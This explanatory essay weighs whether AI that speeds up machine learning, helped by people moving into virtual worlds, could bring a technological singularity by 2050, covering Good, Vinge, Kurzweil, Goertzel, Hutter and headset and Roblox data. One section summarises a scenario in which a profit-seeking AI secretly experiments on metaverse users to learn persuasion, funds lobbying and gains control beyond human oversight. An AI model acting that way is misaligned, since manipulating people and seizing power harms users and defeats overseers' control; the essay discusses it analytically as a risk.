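# Could AI that speeds up machine learning bring a technological singularity by 2050?

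## What is a technological singularity, and what would count as one by 2050?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. In most accounts, it starts with artificial intelligence (AI) that can do research, including research on machines, so that each advance could help bring about the next. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s.

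One argument places a singularity around the middle of this century. It holds that people are moving more of their lives into virtual environments, which are computer-run settings ranging from websites to shared 3D worlds. Software can record what people do there, and machines can learn from those recordings and act in the same settings. Machine learning would then speed up, machines would overtake people, and runaway progress would follow. Writers have meant different things by "singularity", and how much evidence the argument needs depends on which meaning it uses.

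### Origins of the idea

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of one of the founders of computing, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and human life were changing at an accelerating rate. The trend seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. This one-sentence summary, in Ulam's words, describes progress in general and mentions neither a date nor intelligent machines.

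Seven years later, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

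The argument doesn't show that a machine able to design a better machine could design a much better one, or do so quickly. Good came closest to addressing this problem in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, it was "fairly probable" that double the money would buy ultraintelligence. He gave no calculation to support this guess about how hard it is to go beyond human-level intelligence, and much of the later dispute depends on the same guess.

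In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) shifted the emphasis to what people can foresee. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads, while natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die. Vinge thought that minds able to run such experiments much faster than humans would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and that people would have to discard their old models of the world. He listed four routes to this: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

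Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Computer hardware would stop improving much in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the design work needed for further improvement. The world would have very powerful machines and perhaps a golden age, but then progress would end. Vinge thought that von Neumann had probably meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect essential to a singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would be only a "glut of technical riches".

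The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gave the word its most popular meaning: a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The central change he predicts is a merger of human thought with technology, after which no distinction will remain between human and machine, or between physical and virtual reality. But in *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil calls the merger "just the precursor" to the singularity, which would come when non-biological intelligence had redesigned itself in ever quicker cycles until people without enhancement could no longer follow. He sets the date at 2045, largely by extrapolating hardware trends, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

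Runaway self-improvement, unpredictability and the merger of humans with machines are separate claims, and none requires the others. An AI system could improve itself rapidly, for example, while people stayed as they are. Kurzweil forecasts that by 2100 the non-biological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided brain. Such a specific forecast is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that the future lies behind an "opaque wall". Kurzweil sees the singularity as a break in history mainly from the viewpoint of people who have not merged with machines.

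Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for the same chain of events, leading fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Separate definitions are more useful. An intelligence explosion is a chain in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. A technological singularity is the period of unpredictable progress that such a chain might cause. The distinction is useful because the chain could run for a few rounds inside a laboratory and stop before it had changed much outside.

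### Levels of ability and speeds of change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters differ widely on how capable a system must be to count as AGI, so a forecast date means little without its definition. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is slightly stricter, since the machine must outperform everyone in every intellectual field.

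Vinge called a mind of human quality that ran faster "weakly" superhuman, while "strong" superhumanity would involve a different quality of thought. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Speed alone could still matter a great deal for research, because a human-quality mind, unlike a dog's, can already do science.

Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level machines to far superior ones. A rapid take-off happens within a few years, and a slow one takes longer, possibly decades. Vinge cited a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take only hours.

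### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a well-defined, finite value. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many proponents of a technological singularity predict only exponential growth, as in the function 2^t, which doubles in every unit of time but is finite at every date. By contrast, the function 1/(1 − t) grows hyperbolically towards a singularity at t = 1, doubling at ever shorter intervals and increasing without limit.

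The table compares two invented quantities. Both start at 1 and first double after ten years. The exponential one follows 2^(t/10) and the hyperbolic one follows 20/(20 − t), with t in years.

| Level | Exponential: year reached | Exponential: length of last doubling | Hyperbolic: year reached | Hyperbolic: length of last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 years | 10 | 10 years |
| 4 | 20 | 10 years | 15 | 5 years |
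| 8 | 30 | 10 years | 17.5 | 2.5 years |
| 16 | 40 | 10 years | 18.75 | 15 months |
| 1,024 | 100 | 10 years | 19.98 | about 7 days |
| No finite limit | never | – | 20 | – |

No real quantity can follow the hyperbolic curve to its end, because energy, materials and the speed of light are all finite. If past data fit such a curve, the pattern will probably break before the date at which the formula gives infinity. But a technological singularity does not require any quantity to become infinite. A dozen rapid doublings followed by a plateau could be enough to make every existing forecasting method fail.

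Kurzweil accepts this. He uses the curve 1/x to explain the word's origin, but says growth rates in his own forecast stay finite, though extreme enough to look like a rupture. For information technology he describes "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Doubling times then shrink, as they do on the hyperbolic curve, but the quantity stays finite at every date.

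Growth with a constant doubling time is a weaker candidate for a singularity than it looks. Kurzweil illustrates its power with a lake on which lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of the water when the owner leaves on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later. The owner is shocked because he watched the area, but he could have predicted the day by counting doublings. Walsh raises the related objection that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so whether intelligence is "exploding" depends on how one measures it. He simply assumes that some reasonable scale exists.

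A trend that continues at its known rate therefore remains predictable, however large the totals become. For prediction to fail, the doubling time has to fall well below its earlier value. Whether AI that speeds up AI research would shorten it that much depends on how fast further improvements become harder to find.

### What makes machine learning improve

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program acquires abilities from examples or from trial, instead of following rules written by programmers. The usual model today is an artificial neural network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) describes it as many simple, similar units with connections between them, whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. During training, the computer runs examples through the network many times, each time measuring how far the output is from the desired one and shifting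 the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text in this way. The network picks up general patterns if the examples are numerous and varied, but it may only memorise the examples if there are few.

Training has three inputs: data, compute and an algorithm. Data are the examples. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run the system. The algorithm is the procedure, including the network's design and the rule for adjusting its parameters. Improving any of the three can improve performance. More text gives a language model more patterns to learn, more compute allows a larger network or longer training, and a better algorithm gets more out of the same text and chips.

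Erden attributes the practical success of large networks mainly to better hardware and to the wide availability of data in certain fields. Walsh similarly wrote in 2016 that advances in speech and image recognition had come largely from bigger data sets and deeper networks, which needed more processing power, while every improvement to the learning algorithms had taken human researchers hard work. Getting better at recognising speech did not make a system better at designing learning algorithms. That was a fair description of the systems of 2016, but it does not settle what happens once a system learns programming or AI research itself.

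The two halves of the argument from virtual life rely on different inputs. Recording more of what people do adds data. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described works through algorithms and through the design of chips, which provide compute. Many more recordings could therefore make models considerably more capable without starting a chain of machines that design machines. Not all data have to come from people, however. In reinforcement learning, a system produces its own data by trying actions, and actions that earn a reward become more likely. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network that learned partly in this way.

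### Three tests for 2050

People in the industry already speak of the singularity as happening now. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that it had arrived, while describing the change as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Three separate tests help in judging such statements and the argument from virtual life.

- **Capability:** machines surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work. AGI, which need only match people, is the threshold.
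- **Pace:** progress itself speeds up steeply. Doubling times fall far below their earlier values across technology in general, and not only in scores on AI benchmarks.
- **Date:** both of these happen by about 2050.

Machines could pass the capability test but fail the pace test, as Walsh expected. In 2016 he predicted superhuman machines in 30 or 40 years, without a runaway increase in ability. He offers a case in which each generation of a self-improving system gains only half as much as the one before. If human ability is 100 on some scale, the first machine starts there, and the next generation adds 50 points, later generations add 25, then 12.5, and so on. Every machine after the first is better than people, and the improvements never stop, but ability never reaches 200.

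The example limits how able a single machine can become, but that need not limit the pace of progress. If a machine at 190 on that scale were cheap and fast, millions of copies could run and push science and engineering ahead very quickly. Cost and speed therefore matter as well as ability. If each copy needed as much money and time as the team of experts it replaced, the machine would pass the capability test, but research would continue at roughly its old rate. Good recognized that cost mattered and expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be extremely expensive.

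Progress might also speed up while machines remained worse than people at much intellectual work, for instance if narrow tools removed the slowest steps in many laboratories. That would resemble the general acceleration Ulam reported, but it would lack the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered essential to a singularity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that any picture of 2050 that leaves out human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false. His argument is a reason not to dismiss the capability test, but it leaves open how fast change would follow. Walsh's 30 or 40 years would end between 2046 and 2056, which could be before or after 2050. The length of the take-off matters as much as when AGI arrives. If AGI came in 2045 and a slow take-off lasted twenty years, the world of 2050 could have machines as able as people in nearly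 every field and still be predictable by ordinary forecasting.

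## How is a move into virtual life supposed to lead to machines that surpass us?

The argument from virtual life has six premises. No single author seems to have stated all of them together, but writers have defended most of them separately. In order, they are:

1. A growing share of human life takes place in virtual environments.
2. Software records what people do there, and programs can act there without robot bodies.
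3. The recordings, and the chance to act, speed up machine learning.
4. The better systems that result take over machine-learning research.
5. The gain feeds on itself, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner.
6. All of this happens by about 2050.

Premise 1 is about society, and surveys of how people spend their time can test it. Premises 2 to 4 are about engineering. Premises 5 and 6 are about growth, and they could be false even if premises 2 to 4 are true, because further progress may become harder as fast as machines become better at making it.

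| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| 1. People are moving | Recordings and human teachers stop becoming more plentiful, though machines can still learn from old recordings or in environments without people |
| 2. Software can record and act there | Virtual life leaves little to learn from, and machines need robots in order to practise |
| 3. Learning speeds up | Virtual life makes no difference to AI progress, which may still come by other means |
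| 4. Machines take over the research | Machines improve, but human researchers still set the pace |
| 5. The gain feeds on itself | Research speeds up once and then continues at a steady rate |
| 6. By about 2050 | A singularity may still happen, but later |

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true is about 26 percent. A singularity could still be more likely than that, because premises 4 to 6 could all be true even if people spent no more time online than they do now.

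The step from better learning to automated research (premises 3 and 4) is the weakest, since skill at other tasks need not carry over to designing learning algorithms. It is more plausible when machines learn from records of programmers and scientists at work, because a record of someone writing and testing code shows the work that machines would have to take over. But programmers already work on computers, so those records can exist without the rest of humanity moving into virtual life.

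### Data, teachers and a place to act

Virtual life could speed up machine learning in three ways, and people would have to do very different things for each. A program that controls a cook in a virtual kitchen can serve as an example.

People can be a source of data. The program studies recordings of thousands of users cooking and learns to predict what they do next. The users don't need to know the program exists, and the recordings may be years old.

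People can also teach the program. While it cooks, for example, a user can tell it that it has left the stove on, or show it how to chop an onion. Such lessons take up somebody's time, but they deal with mistakes the program really makes, so a few may be worth many hours of recordings.

The program can instead learn by acting in the virtual kitchen itself. It can practice cooking rice ten thousand times, at almost no cost, until it gets it right. Nobody has to be present, and a company can build the kitchen for this purpose alone. If most of the benefit comes from this kind of practice, the argument doesn't depend on whether people are moving into virtual environments.

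Human teachers also limit how fast a machine can learn. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter considers what happens when an agent (a program that acts) speeds up but its surroundings do not. It has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. But it also receives less new information relative to the amount of thinking it does, and there may be a limit to how much it can learn by thinking about a few observations. He compares this to working with colleagues who take very long to respond. Human users would seem similarly slow to a fast program. Powerful enough computers could run an empty virtual kitchen at a thousand times normal speed, but they could not speed up a user who comments on the cooking.

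### Goertzel's talking parrots

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who headed the software company Novamente, worked out a detailed plan for using people as teachers. Goertzel (2007) described the starting point in a talk. Novamente's software controlled a humanoid figure in a small 3D simulation, and a human teacher controlled another. The early lessons suited an infant, such as playing fetch or remembering that a hidden object still exists. The team preferred a simulation to a physical robot largely because it was cheaper and easier for programmers in different places to share.

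This arrangement needed one teacher for each pupil. Goertzel suggested that a large public world could eventually take its place, with "baby" AIs living among human-controlled avatars. His example was Second Life, an immersive world whose residents build nearly everything in it. It had about 3.4 million residents at the time.

The October 2007 essay *A.I. Meets the Metaverse* proposed virtual talking parrots controlled by software. Masses of users would teach them to speak, and all of the parrots would draw on one shared knowledge base, so whatever one user taught one bird could help every other bird. If a million users each spent ten minutes a day with a parrot, the knowledge base would receive about 19 years of round-the-clock teaching every day. Much of it would be repetition, because users would teach many of the same greetings.

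In UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007), an interview from the month before the essay, Goertzel gave further reasons for choosing virtual worlds. Robots had often been costly and slow to work with, whereas a virtual body cost little. Online games already contained AI characters, but these needed only a narrow set of behaviours, while residents of an open world might talk about or try anything. Virtual worlds offered contact with people, but they lacked realistic physics, chemistry and biology, so he was less hopeful about evolving artificial life there.

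Perception is also easier for a program in a virtual world. A robot has to work out from camera images that there is a ball in front of it, whereas a program in a virtual world can query its surroundings like a database, according to Digital Trends' *AIs May Call Virtual Worlds Home*. But a program that has always looked up the position of the ball has learned nothing about recognising one by sight.

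Goertzel argued in his essay that success would depend on solving the system's architecture and learning methods, as well as on crowds of teachers. He wrote that virtual worlds could "accelerate and catalyze" the development of AGI, and he forecast a shift within three to seven years, or between 2010 and 2014.

The essay also equates the singularity with human-level intelligence, which is only the threshold of the capability test. A parrot that learned to talk as well as its owners would not by that alone speed up technological progress. The plan therefore supports premise 3, and premises 4 and 5 need other arguments.

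### From virtual pets to chatbots

Ward (2007) reported in BBC News's *Online worlds to be AI incubators* that Novamente's first AIs would be pets, followed by more complex talking parrots and babies. By March 2008, the company had demonstrated a virtual pet and planned to release it to users later that year, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* (2008).

Other groups were trying similar things. In the same month, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Bringing Second Life To Life* (2008) announced work on characters that could reason about what other people believe. The Mary Sue's *Second Life Founder Working on Sentient, Dreaming AI* later reported that Philip Rosedale, the founder of Second Life, was working on an AI meant to live and even dream there.

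There seems to be no public record that Novamente released its pets or parrots, or of why it dropped the plan. Goertzel was still presenting virtual pets at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, a year after the planned release. In 2006 he had given a talk about reaching a positive singularity in ten years, if people really tried, and The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he now had seven years left. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) describes him using OpenCog, an AGI system, to control game characters. According to a career note on the website LittleSis, a Hong Kong grant paid six programmers in 2013 and 2014 to work on OpenCog for eventual use in robots, including toys that could learn and bond with their owners.

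The forecast of a shift by 2014 failed, at least for parrots. But the idea of teaching by crowds did not get a fair trial. Novamente had only three full-time people on its AGI project in 2007, with perhaps 40 percent of the system in place, and apparently no crowd ever got a parrot to teach. The episode shows that a world full of potential teachers was of little use without a learner good enough to benefit from them, as Goertzel's own condition implied.

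Language models later did much of what the parrots were meant to do, but in a different way. They first learned English and a great deal of general knowledge from text that people had already written, much of it on the web. Developers then had people teach the models by comparing their answers, and used reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind more likely. Chatbot users supplied further ratings. The shared knowledge base also has a counterpart, since millions of users can talk to copies of one model with the same parameters.

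Unlike Goertzel's parrots, which were supposed to learn by interacting with others, a chatbot usually learns most of what it knows before it meets its users, and its parameters don't normally change during a conversation. The parrots would also have had bodies, so that a bird could connect the word "ball" with a thing it had fetched. People disagreed long before chatbots about whether a learner needs such experience to become generally intelligent. But language models became useful at a very wide range of tasks without it, which weakens the case that immersive worlds are necessary. Bjorn (2024) also notes that AI can exist without the metaverse, the popular name for a network of immersive worlds.

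This makes the definition of a virtual environment important to the whole argument. If the term includes websites, people's move online did help machines learn on an enormous scale. If it includes only shared 3D worlds, the largest gains so far came from elsewhere.

### Bots that pass for people

Programs can act on the internet without a body, as premise 2 requires, and some writers treat this as itself a sign of the singularity. In her doctoral dissertation, *Exploring the Differences Between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Priyadarshini (2021) introduces the term "cyber singularity" for a singularity that happens in cyberspace. She expects it to lead eventually to a technological singularity and claims that the first signs have already appeared.

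Priyadarshini starts from Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence and a fifth he added later, networks of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects. She points out that cybersecurity is closely connected to all of these except the biomedical one. She then looks for programs in cyberspace that behave intelligently. Her main examples are bots that get past the tests websites use to keep them out, such as captchas, which ask a visitor to read distorted letters or pick out images. She argues that if such programs exist, a cyber singularity is possible.

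The bots are good evidence that programs can act where people act and that websites have trouble telling the two apart, but they are poor evidence for a singularity in Vinge's sense. A program that gets past a captcha has matched people at one small task, which doesn't show whether it can improve itself or speed up research. Priyadarshini supports her case with set theory, arguing that observations based on it are hard to disprove. Set theory can show that a bot belongs to the set of intelligent systems once someone has defined that set, but the definition still has to be a good one. Another chapter of the same dissertation is titled "AI cannot understand memes", which suggests that the systems she studied had uneven abilities.

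### Learning what users want, and what works on them

Martin Schmalzried, a communication researcher, gives virtual worlds a more active part in the development of AGI. In *A philosophical and ontological perspective on Artificial General Intelligence and the Metaverse* (2024), he imagines a metaverse that an advanced AI both generates and controls. The AI adjusts to users' reactions and, over many rounds, learns which experiences people enjoy and which they dislike. He calls this a "secure sandbox" because its operators can control and monitor every scenario. He adds that the speed of this loop matters because a world that obeyed every wish instantly would bewilder its users, and one that responded too slowly would frustrate them.

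Schmalzried finds today's chatbots inadequate because each person talks to one separately, as if every cell in a body had its own miniature brain. He wants feedback from all of humanity to flow into a single system at once, which goes well beyond Goertzel's shared knowledge base. His proposal draws on an unusual metaphysics in which the world people perceive is a symbolic picture of possible inner states, and an AGI would have the Earth as its body and humans as its cells. The feedback loop doesn't depend on this metaphysics, but he presents no experiment and no estimate of how much faster a machine would learn. He is mainly concerned with calibrating an AGI's behaviour to human preferences, which would not necessarily make it more capable.

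The same loop could teach a machine how to manipulate its users. *Apocalypse now*, a short opinion column by Hellström and Bensch (2022), argues that an AI could become dangerous in this way long before anyone builds AGI. It would need some influence on the world, a basic ability to discover causes, and a model of the world in which to try things out, which the metaverse could provide.

Their argument depends on the difference between observing and intervening. On hot days, a grocery store may sell more and use more electricity. A program that only analyzes the store's records can't tell whether one causes the other, but someone could find out by turning up the lights and watching sales. In a metaverse, an AI could run such experiments on people automatically, for example by sending artificial avatars into meetings to discover which arguments persuade which kinds of people.

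Hellström and Bensch then imagine an AI whose goal is to maximise its company's profits. It starts by recommending purchases and goes on to create virtual influencers. Later it uses scholarships and campaign grants to reward people who happen to favour lower taxes and weaker rules on AI. Through lobbying, it eventually gains control over salaries, credit cards and electricity. Because the power it has helps it gain more, its power grows exponentially, up to what they call a "power singularity", when people can no longer understand or control how it gains more.

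They offer the story as an illustration, and it depends on many people agreeing to hand things over. It is relevant here because it uses the first two premises, and the part of premise 3 about acting in virtual worlds, but leads to a different conclusion. Machines learn a great deal from virtual life, and people lose control as a result. But the machines need not surpass people at most intellectual work, and science and technology need not speed up, so a power singularity could fail both the capability test and the pace test.

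### Societies of software minds

None of these proposals explains why each gain should speed up the next. Hutter discusses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of an argument for this that goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because researchers need two years of work to double it. Once AI systems as able as those researchers do the work, the first doubling still takes two years. But the systems then run on computers twice as fast, so they complete the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the following doubling takes six months. This is hyperbolic growth, in which speed mathematically becomes infinite after four years.

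The result depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work. If each one took twice as much work as the last, the researchers' extra speed would only offset the extra work, and every doubling would still take two years.

Hutter also asks what such a process would be like for those involved. He imagines a virtual society of software minds, perhaps beginning as copies of human minds in a world like Second Life, that are intelligent enough to build more intelligent successors. A modest present-day relative is Project Sid, in which Robert Yang's company Altera let 1,000 software agents loose in the game Minecraft, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* describes. What happens in Hutter's society depends on its supply of computing power:

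- **A fixed supply.** The society changes, with new inventions, fashions and perhaps sudden collapses, but Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion "seems implausible" even if the minds improve their algorithms.
- **A growing supply that speeds up everything equally.** The minds and their surroundings accelerate together, so the inhabitants notice nothing, except that the world outside appears to slow down.
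- **A growing supply that adds more minds.** No individual becomes faster or cleverer. A larger society may produce more inventions per year, but Hutter sees no clear rule that larger groups decide more intelligently.

People outside the accelerating society could at first record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind until they could measure only crude statistics. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise, so a very efficient society might look like noise to anyone watching. He concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from both inside and outside.

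That conclusion is most convincing for a society that keeps to itself. A society that sent out designs for medicines or machines would be hard to overlook, whatever happened inside it. If it ran a thousand times faster than ours, its inventions might pass the pace test even if none of its members was cleverer than a person. But some work would still depend on the outside world. Hutter notes that a virtual world is not suited to discovering new physics, and that real factories would have to build the faster computers that the insiders designed.

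A virtual world also limits how intelligent its inhabitants can usefully become. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a player could learn the perfect strategy, and nobody could surpass it however fast the computers ran. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although no computer could calculate it in practice. The real world is far richer, and Hutter doubts that people are near the limit of useful intelligence in it, though he cannot rule it out. For machines that develop in virtual environments, the richness of those environments matters as much as the time they spend there.

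### Where 2050 comes from

No author appears to tie a move into virtual life explicitly to 2050. Those who connected virtual worlds with the singularity mostly expected results much sooner. Besides the forecast in his essay, Goertzel thought in 2007 that computer scientists could quite possibly build a powerful AGI by 2020, or within five years if Novamente got enough money and everything went right. He expected the slower route, emulating the human brain, to take until about 2040. UgoTrade suggested that a singularity might be "a mere decade away". It also quotes the futurist Jamais Cascio, who described four scenarios for the metaverse as possible pathways to a singularity but gave no date in the quoted passages.

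Dates nearer the middle of the century come from other reasoning. In 2012, Hutter reported a belief, based on extrapolating the growth of computing power, that a single computer would match the raw computing power of a human brain in 20 to 30 years, or between 2032 and 2042. Kurzweil's date of 2045 has a similar basis, and he treats the blurring of physical and virtual reality as a result of the merger between people and machines, not its cause. Reporting on the 2007 Singularity Summit in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) named 2050 as the latest date for a super-smart AI, but he did not derive it from virtual life.

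To get a date from the argument itself, someone would have to estimate how quickly people are moving into virtual environments, how much a given amount of recorded activity or teaching improves a machine, and how much those improvements speed up AI research. Goertzel, Schmalzried and Hutter offer no such figures.

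## Are people in fact moving into virtual environments?

People have moved much of their lives onto ordinary screens, but only a small part into immersive worlds, which are shared 3D environments they enter through an avatar. The evidence for the first premise of the argument from virtual life is therefore strong if websites count as virtual environments, but weak if only immersive worlds do.

### Headsets and glasses

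A virtual reality headset replaces the wearer's view of the room with a computer-generated scene, while a mixed reality headset adds computer images to that view. Yearly headset shipments peaked at 11.2 million units in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in TelecomLead's *AR/VR headset market faces 2025 decline before strong rebound in 2026*.

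Recent shipment totals conflict. MacTech's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026* (2026) reports that Omdia, another research firm, counted 1.9 million devices in that period, 38.7 percent fewer than a year earlier. IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* reports a 5.1 percent rise for the second quarter. The firms cover different periods and may count different devices, but both combine headsets with display glasses, which are light spectacles that typically plug into a phone and show its picture as a large screen. Each firm also gives market shares, which make it possible to separate the two.

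| Change from a year earlier | Omdia, first half of 2026 | IDC, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All devices | down 38.7% | up 5.1% |
| Headsets (calculated) | down about 49% | down about 23% |
| Display glasses (calculated) | up about 55% | up about 75% |

According to both firms, the market for headsets is shrinking steeply while the market for glasses grows. Omdia's analyst Qiran Ju says that buyers of glasses accept less immersion in return for easier use, and use them for familiar activities such as watching videos. Someone who watches a film this way is using a new screen rather than entering a shared world.

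Shipments of smart glasses without displays are growing even faster. IDC (2026) puts them at about 2.25 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 167 percent. People who wear these glasses stay in the physical world, and some models have cameras that could let software record life there.

Price explains part of the decline in headsets. Meta, which makes the market-leading Quest headsets, raised its prices in April 2026 because demand from AI had made memory chips more expensive. IDC expects that demand to keep memory scarce beyond 2027.

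IDC forecasts that shipments will recover, growing 78.6 percent in 2027 and an average of 38.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2030. In 2025, it forecast a similar recovery starting a year earlier, with growth of 87 percent in 2026 and an average of 38.6 percent a year until 2029. It now expects 9.5 percent growth in 2026. Omdia's *XR Headwear Market Set for Growth From 2027* forecasts growth of only 4.8 percent in 2027, to 6.5 million devices, which would still be far below the 2021 peak.

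### Horizon Worlds and Roblox

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to show its commitment to the metaverse. Alnilin's Arabic article *هل فشل مشروع الميتافيرس الذي غيّر زوكربيرج اسم فيسبوك من أجله؟* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's head, predicted the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. Reality Labs, the division responsible for it, lost $19.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $2.2 billion. It lost about $85.6 billion from the start of 2021 to the middle of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, it lost another $4.13 billion and its revenue fell 6 percent to $443 million, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026).

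These sums also cover smart glasses and other hardware, so they overstate what Meta has spent on virtual worlds. Still, they show that a lack of money was not the obstacle. Meta (2026) expects the division to lose $18–19 billion this year and about $15 billion in 2027, as it shifts investment to other areas, "primarily AI".

Meta has largely moved Horizon Worlds, its immersive world, off headsets. UploadVR's *Meta "Explicitly Separating" Horizon Worlds From Quest* reports that Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, said virtual reality was "growing less quickly than we hoped", and that executives announced Horizon Worlds would become almost exclusively mobile. In March 2026 Meta decided to remove it from headsets altogether, then partly reversed the decision within days. Users can still visit existing worlds in a headset, but since 15 June nobody has been able to build,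 publish or update one there (Sutrich, *Horizon Worlds is officially dead on VR*). Meta is now moving most of the worlds to Horizon Create, an app for making and playing 2D and 3D mobile games (Luna, 2026, *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*).

Meta says that monthly users of Horizon Worlds on phones more than quadrupled in 2025, but it has not said how many there are, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the increase is large. Alnilin cites an estimate that people have downloaded the app about 45 million times and spent only $1.1 million in it. Meta also says that 86 percent of the time people spend in its headsets goes to other companies' apps. Some of those apps are also shared worlds, so the failure of Horizon Worlds does not show that headset owners dislike shared worlds in general.

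Roblox, a platform of user-made 3D games, provides much better evidence for a move into immersive worlds. People enter the games through avatars, usually on a phone or computer without a headset. Roblox had 151.5 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, up 70 percent in a year, according to GamesBeat's *Roblox had 151M daily active users in Q3 2025*. That is more than forty times the number of residents Second Life had in 2007, when Goertzel hoped to find teachers there for his virtual parrots.

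WN Hub's *Roblox reports third-quarter results that surpass expectations* (2025) reports that users spent 39.6 billion hours on Roblox in the third quarter of 2025. That is about 2 hours and 50 minutes a day for each daily user. The same figures imply about two and a half hours a year earlier, so both the number of users and the time each one spent were rising. About two thirds of daily users were over 13, so the platform is not used only by young children.

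But growth that depends on hit games can reverse. WN Hub's *Roblox Report* attributes much of the increase to three games, each of which drew more simultaneous players at its peak than the whole platform had a year before. Daily users slipped to 144 million in the next quarter, still 69 percent more than a year earlier, according to GamesBeat's *Roblox stock rises 20% after earnings*.

Even at its busiest, Roblox took up a very small share of humanity's waking time. Its 39.6 billion hours come to about 430 million a day, or about a third of 1 percent of the total if the world's 8.2 billion people are awake for 16 hours a day. Fortnite, Minecraft and other shared games would raise the share, but reaching even 5 percent would take many platforms as large as Roblox.

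### Forecasts of a mass move

In February 2022, the research firm Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2026 a quarter of all people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse for work, shopping, education, social life or entertainment. Gartner defined a metaverse as a collective, persistent virtual space that offered "enhanced immersive experiences" and that people could enter with any device from a tablet to a headset. It expected activities then spread over separate platforms to eventually merge into a single environment, with an economy that ran on digital currencies and non-fungible tokens (tradeable digital certificates of ownership).

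A quarter of the world's population is about two billion people. Even if every Roblox account belonged to a different person and every daily user stayed for at least an hour, Roblox at its peak had less than a thirteenth of that number. The platforms have also remained separate. The forecast failed by a wide margin, even with phone and tablet users included.

Gartner's prediction would come true if "metaverse" meant anything people do online, but it would already have been true when Gartner made it. A writer arguing from virtual life would make the same mistake by counting billions of internet users as evidence that people are moving into virtual environments, and then drawing conclusions about machines that learn in 3D worlds.

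Experts were more cautious than Gartner in the same months. *The Metaverse in 2040* (Anderson and Rainie, 2022) reports a survey that the Pew Research Center and Elon University conducted in February and March 2022. They invited more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public, and 624 responded. Asked whether by 2040 the metaverse would be a much more refined, "truly fully-immersive, well-functioning aspect of daily life" for at least half a billion people, 54 percent said that it would and 46 percent that it would not.

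The survey's threshold was a quarter of the number implied by Gartner's forecast, and the metaverse had fourteen more years to reach it, yet almost half of the respondents expected it to fall short. But the survey question also required full immersion, and Gartner's forecast did not. The respondents were not a random sample, and people with a strong interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer. The small majority therefore shows that informed people disagreed, but it is of little use as an estimate of probability.

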